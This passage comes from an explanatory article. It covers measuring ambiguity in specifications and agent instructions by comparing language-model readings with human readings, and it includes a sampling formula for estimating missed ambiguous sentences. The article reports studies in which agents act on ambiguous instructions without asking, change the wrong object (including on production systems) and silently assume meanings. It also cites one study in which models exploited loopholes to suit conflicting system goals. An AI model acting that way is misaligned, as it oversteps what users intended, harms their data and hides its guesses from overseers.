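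The prompt may explain part of this gap. Purushothama and colleagues added an instruction to the original survey material, telling GPT-4 to consider "just how 'internal source' would be understood by ordinary speakers". A bathtub inside the house is clearly an internal source, and the obvious objection to the claim is that paint isn't water. GPT-4 may therefore have been answering a narrower question than people were.

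### Phrasing, order and gender

The phrasing of a question affects models' readings much more than it should. Purushothama and colleagues asked about each insurance dispute in nine ways. For example, they reversed "yes or no" to "no or yes", listed the answers as options A and B, or asked whether the model disagreed that the person was covered. Models gave the same judgment under every phrasing in only nine of the 2,070 dispute-model pairs.

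That count makes the better models look less stable than they were. GPT-4 gave the same judgment under at least seven of the nine phrasings for 125 of the 138 disputes. One phrasing asked whether the model disagreed with the statement that the person was *not* covered, which Purushothama and colleagues admit is hard even for people. But even without the four phrasings that most often produced a minority answer, the answers were unanimous on only 33% of the items. Some of the smaller models' answers barely varied from one dispute to another. With the simple yes-or-no question, three of these models gave the same answer to all 138.

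When different prompts serve as a model panel, a model that loses track of a double negative will give conflicting answers even if the policy is clear. To measure ambiguity in the policy, a researcher should therefore vary the prompt without reversing the meaning of "yes" and check that the model's answers agree on clear cases.

The order of the options also affects the models' answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the higher noun in 8.4% of the ambiguous English sentences when that noun came first and 23.2% when it came second, so its answer must have changed for at least 14.8% of the sentences. In Korean, Llama 3.1 chose the higher noun 55.2% of the time when it came first but only 22.9% when it came second, so the order reversed its overall preference. Lee and colleagues describe the models as generally consistent across orders, which understates these shifts.

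Shore and colleagues also found that gender affected the models' answers more than people's. On the clear sentences with five options, GPT-4o gave the "definitely" answer for the intended person 52.3% of the time when the names and pronouns were male and 34.9% when they were female. For Llama 3.1, the figures were 47.9% and 29.3%, and for people they were 52.9% and 49.1%. A requirement that describes a user as "she" could therefore produce different model answers from the same requirement with "he", even though people find the two about equally ambiguous.

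### What is known about newer models?

These studies used old models: GPT-4 dates from 2023, and GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 from 2024. Newer models are better at working out what a pronoun refers to. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (Hartmann, 2026), 73 people and more than 40 model configurations classified "they" in 174 Reddit comments as referring to a group, a specific person or an unspecified one. The best model, Kimi K3, was right 94.5% of the time, compared with 86.2% for a majority vote of the people and an average of 78.5% for the more accurate half of them.

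Higher accuracy could make a model panel less likely to show where people disagree. Two models that are each right 94.5% of the time must agree on at least 89% of the comments, including many that people would misread. Hartmann left out comments in which "they" was perfectly ambiguous, so the accuracy figures don't show how the models would answer when there is no right answer. But Hartmann has published every human and model answer, so researchers could compare how people and models split on the remaining comments.

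According to Purushothama and colleagues, Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider (2026) followed up the insurance study by collecting new human judgments and testing a newer model, GPT-5. With reasoning turned on, GPT-5 was fairly stable across phrasings, but its answers still didn't correlate well with people's. Schneider and Anastasopoulos (2026) add in *Speaking of Language* that the newest models they discuss still sometimes give implausible answers to yes-or-no questions. Greater stability is useful if a model has the right reading, but it also removes some of the variation that might have revealed a second reading.

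*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) asked people and models 25 questions about what is reasonable in legal situations, and again the models' answers varied less than people's, even on questions where the two groups' typical answers were close. The questions called for judgments about conduct rather than readings of ambiguous text, but the results show that a model panel can match the average human answer and still understate how much people disagree. Labelling studies such as *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* are more encouraging, because the models disagreed more on the texts that divided people.

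One benchmark could test whether newer models can predict when people will disagree about insurance wording. *Thomson* (2026) describes a task from LegalBench, a collection of legal tests for language models, with 138 insurance claims, apparently the same ones. If people disagreed strongly about a claim, the correct answer is "it's ambiguous". Unlike most ambiguity benchmarks, this one bases its labels on disagreement among readers.

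No published study appears to have run the most relevant test for requirements, which would compare language models' readings of Chantree's 138 coordination examples, or of the 200 pronouns from Yang and colleagues' surveys, with the human answers. In November 2026, Hartmann knew of only one other study that compared how people and language models resolve references, the one by Shore and colleagues. Both datasets already have at least 13 human judgments per example, so a researcher would only need to collect the models' readings and count how many examples fall into each of the five outcomes.

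## Can model readers stand in for human readers?

Whether models can stand in for human readers depends on who will act on the text. If a team of people will build from a specification, those people need to agree on what it means, and models help only if they disagree about the same sentences that people do. If an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks using software tools) will act on an instruction, that agent is the reader that matters. It has to choose the writer's intended meaning every time it runs.

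### One instruction, two sets of readers

In an invented example, a writer gives this instruction: "Check the staging database against the production database and, if they differ, restore it from last night's backup." By "it," the writer means the staging database, which is a copy for testing. The production database holds real customer orders, and restoring it would erase the day's orders.

Suppose the sentence appears in a manual for 20 human operators, and 12 take "it" to mean staging while eight take it to mean production. The most common reading has a certainty of 60%, so the sentence is nocuous at a threshold of 80%. The writer should name the database, however a model would read the sentence.

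Suppose the writer plans to give the instruction to an agent, and first tests four agents 20 times each on a copy of the system.

| Agent | Restores staging | Restores production | Asks first | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 | 0 | Always right, although people divide |
| B | 0 | 20 | 0 | Always wrong |
| C | 17 | 3 | 0 | Usually right |
| D | 4 | 0 | 16 | Safe, but often waits for an answer |

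Agents A and B both have an entropy of zero, so entropy doesn't distinguish them. The writer needs to know the share of runs that match the intended reading, which may not be the most common one.

Agent C would pass the 0.8 threshold, since its leading reading has a certainty of 85%. But if the databases differ on ten nights, the chance that it restores production at least once is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%. A human operator who has settled on a reading will probably keep it, whereas an agent with no memory of earlier runs may choose again each night.

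Even agent A, which didn't make the mistake in 20 runs, could still have a substantial error rate. An agent that made the mistake 14% of the time would get through 20 runs without one about 5% of the time. Ruling out an error rate of 1% with the same confidence would take about 300 runs. Replacing "it" with "the staging database" is much easier, and also helps any person who has to approve the agent's actions.

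### Do agents ask or guess?

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 69 routine operations tasks, such as deleting an old branch of code. Each instruction had 32 versions. Some named the target exactly, while others used phrases such as "the old one" that could refer to several objects. The agents were five combinations of three models and three *harnesses*, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. They could act without approval.

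Among runs in which an agent acted, 67.9% did what the writer intended and nothing more when the instruction named the target exactly. With the least certain targets, 8.6% did, and 75.1% changed the wrong object. Agents still acted in 36% to 81% of the runs with these targets, depending on the combination. The low success rate comes from acting without asking rather than from poor reading, since nobody could have known which object the writer meant.

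Across all versions, the agents asked a question in 1.7% to 44.5% of runs. They asked more often as the target became less certain, but possible damage had little effect. They acted in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% on shared or production ones. The harness also affected how often they asked. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex harness but only 10.5% in the OpenCode harness. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by offering it as an explicit action.

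Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found similarly low rates of asking questions in *AM-Bench*, which tested five models in four harnesses. When instructions were ambiguous or missing information, agents asked in an average of 26.6% of runs in one harness and 8.5% to 10.7% in the others. Agents finished the task within the rules 76.5% of the time with complete instructions, but only 25.0% when the goal was ambiguous and 33.7% when the restrictions were ambiguous. Some of this drop occurred because agents that asked got no reply. However, Huang and colleagues estimate that fully answering every question would have raised the 25.0% only to 31.6%, because agents asked so rarely.

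They also ran every task three times. On the incomplete and ambiguous instructions, DeepSeek's V4 Flash succeeded at least once in 39.9% of cases but all three times in only 11.0%, so the outcome varied between runs in about 29% of cases. Some of that variation is ordinary failure rather than the model reading the instructions differently. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) gives more direct evidence that wording contributes. When the researchers in that study clarified instructions before the agents started, more tasks became reliably solvable than stopped being reliably solvable.

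An agent that asked about everything would never misread an instruction, but it would be useless, so *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) paired each task with a nearly identical one on which the agent should refuse or ask. The best of 17 models handled both tasks correctly in 53.3% of the pairs that tested ambiguous actions, and the worst did so in 19.2%. Training may help agents judge when to ask. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026), which was trained to do this, asked about 85.6% of vague instructions and correctly chose whether to ask on about 84% of all instructions, vague and clear.

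When agents guess, they often don't tell the user. *ClarEval* (2026) found that silent assumption was the most common failure of coding agents that had only one turn to respond. For instance, an agent asked to "clean up" data might assume this means deleting every row with a missing value. In *Just Do It!?* (2025), GPT-4.1 had to share notes with someone the user barely knew, and it left the default setting of full access in place.

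Stating an assumption makes a wrong guess easier to catch but doesn't correct it. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, removed or blurred details in questions for three research agents, which search for sources and write long reports. The agents usually showed no sign of noticing. In three of four conditions, their answers suffered more when they stated an assumption and carried on than when they showed no sign of noticing. Wen and colleagues suggest the reason may be that agents notice only the more serious gaps. The citations still supported the reports' claims about as well as with the original questions, so checking them wouldn't reveal that an agent had answered the wrong question.

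An agent's reading can also depend on its other instructions. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) found that models with conflicting goals interpreted ambiguous user requests in whatever way suited their system instructions. A writer should therefore test the agent with the same model, harness, tools and system instructions it will run with. Other models can still suggest readings that the agent missed or, as Tang and colleagues point out, never learned, but their votes don't show what this agent will do.

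### A procedure for screening a specification

For a document that people will use, a team can combine model and human readers as follows.

1. Give each model the sentence with its surrounding text and ask for its reading, without mentioning ambiguity. For the database example, the team could ask what each database will contain afterwards.
2. Merge answers that lead to the same result. "Roll back staging" and "reload the test copy from the backup" are one reading.
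3. Calculate how divided the models are on each sentence, and flag those above a chosen level.
4. Give human readers all the flagged sentences and a random sample of the whole document, mixed together so that nobody knows which ones the models flagged. Ask them for readings too.
5. Rewrite the sentences that divide people, and any that people agree on but the writer meant differently.
6. Test the new wording on people who haven't seen the old version, and compare their readings with what the writer meant.

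Readers who have seen the original already know both readings and may recognise the intended one, so the last step needs people who haven't seen it. Models can't replace them here. In the hemodialysis audit, the model's translations of a rewritten requirement agreed with each other even though the rewrite had lost one of the original's two options.

The procedure resembles the one that *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* recommends for labelling texts. There, researchers first apply their codebook by hand to a small random sample and fix the obvious problems. They then use disagreement among models to choose more texts for people to review. They exclude any model that agrees with people much less than people agree with one another, since its disagreement may only reflect poor ability. For requirements, it would be safer to judge the models on sentences that people find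 clear. Otherwise the team might exclude a model for choosing a reading that a minority of people share.

For an agent's instructions, the team replaces the first three steps with repeated runs of the agent on a copy of the system. It then compares the changes to the copy with what the writer wanted, much as Ji and colleagues did. Asking the agent what it would do is a weaker test, because a model may recognise an ambiguity when questioned and still ignore it when working.

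### Estimating what the models missed

The random sample lets the team estimate how many sentences in the whole document are nocuous, using a formula from Nakamura and colleagues. For each sentence *i*, let *Âᵢ* be 1 if the models flag it and 0 if they don't. Let *Aᵢ* be 1 if people find it nocuous and 0 otherwise, and let *Sᵢ* be 1 if it is in the random sample and 0 otherwise. If there are *N* sentences and each has a chance π of being in the sample, the estimated nocuous share is

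(1/*N*) Σ [*Âᵢ* + (*Sᵢ*/π)(*Aᵢ* − *Âᵢ*)]

The first term is the share that the models flag. The second corrects it by the difference between people and models in the sample, scaled up to the whole document. (In the original, *Aᵢ* records a researcher's judgment that more than one label is defensible. Here it records whether readers actually divide.)

Suppose that models flag 180 of 1,000 sentences, and that a random sample of 100 gives these results.

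| | People divide | People agree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models flag it | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| Models don't flag it | 5 | 80 | 85 |
| Total | 14 | 86 | 100 |

The estimated share is 0.18 + (14 − 15)/100, or 17%. The models' recall in the sample is 9 out of 14, or about 64%, and their precision is 9 out of 15, or 60%.

The random sample is needed because of sentences like the five in the second row. People disagree about them but the models agree, so the models would never flag them. Five in 100 suggests about 50 such sentences in the whole document. If people read only the 180 flagged sentences, they could find out how many flags were false alarms, but not how many nocuous sentences the models had missed. Hand-picking suspicious-looking sentences wouldn't solve this, because the formula requires each sentence's chance of selection.

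A sample of 100 leaves a lot of uncertainty. The 17% has a standard error of about 3.3 percentage points, so the true share could be anywhere from 10% to 24%. The recall is even less certain, since 9 out of 14 is compatible with a true recall anywhere from about 35% to 87%. Each human verdict may also be wrong if the panel is small.

The estimate from the sample alone is that 14% of sentences are nocuous, with a standard error of 3.5 points. The flags barely improve this estimate because they are wrong for 11 of the 100 sentences. People read every flagged sentence anyway, so the team can do better by counting the nocuous ones directly. If 108 of the 180 turn out to be nocuous, the team only needs to estimate the share among the other 820. The result is (108 + 820 × 5/85)/1,000, or about 15.6%, with a standard error of about 2.1 points.

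The sample lets the team estimate how many sentences were missed, but it includes only five of them. After the team rewrites those five, about 40 more will remain in the document. If that is too many, the team can flag sentences at a lower level of disagreement or have people read the whole document.

Nakamura and colleagues applied their method to 4,525 passages about climate change from United Nations speeches to study which countries present it as a security threat. They read 200 at random and judged only 24 (12%) to be ambiguous, but different defensible labels for such passages could reverse the direction of an estimated effect.

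### What the models save, and what they can't replace

In the invented case, having 13 people read all 1,000 sentences would take 13,000 judgments. With screening, they read only the 180 flagged sentences and the 85 others in the sample, which takes 3,445 judgments. They find 113 nocuous sentences, whereas they would expect to find only about 41 in 265 sentences chosen at random. Models can also reread the whole document after every revision, which would be impractical for a human panel.

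The actual savings depend on how closely the models' disagreements match people's, which nobody has measured for requirements. The labelling results suggest that a varied panel of models can do much better than chance. But models share errors, so adding more models helps little.

Models can also agree with one another much more than people do when there is no right answer. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) compared the sentences that people highlighted in 120 web documents with those that 18 models ranked as most important. In a typical document of 70 sentences, with 14 selected by each reader, two people had 4.1 selections in common, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 had 8.7.

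Some of this overlap occurs because people and models both favour sentences of certain lengths and in certain positions. After allowing for that, two people shared 0.6 more sentences than expected, and a typical pair of models shared about 1.3 more. This excess was about 0.8 for pairs of models from 2024 and 2.5 for pairs from 2026. The comparison may exaggerate the gap between people and models, because people highlighted for their own purposes while the models all had the same instructions. Choosing important sentences also differs from interpreting ambiguous ones. Still, if newer models also converge on the same readings, a panel will miss more nocuous sentences after an upgrade, and the team should draw a new random sample whenever it changes the models.

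A team that can't afford human readers can still reread the sentences that model readers flag, as long as it doesn't assume the unflagged ones are safe.
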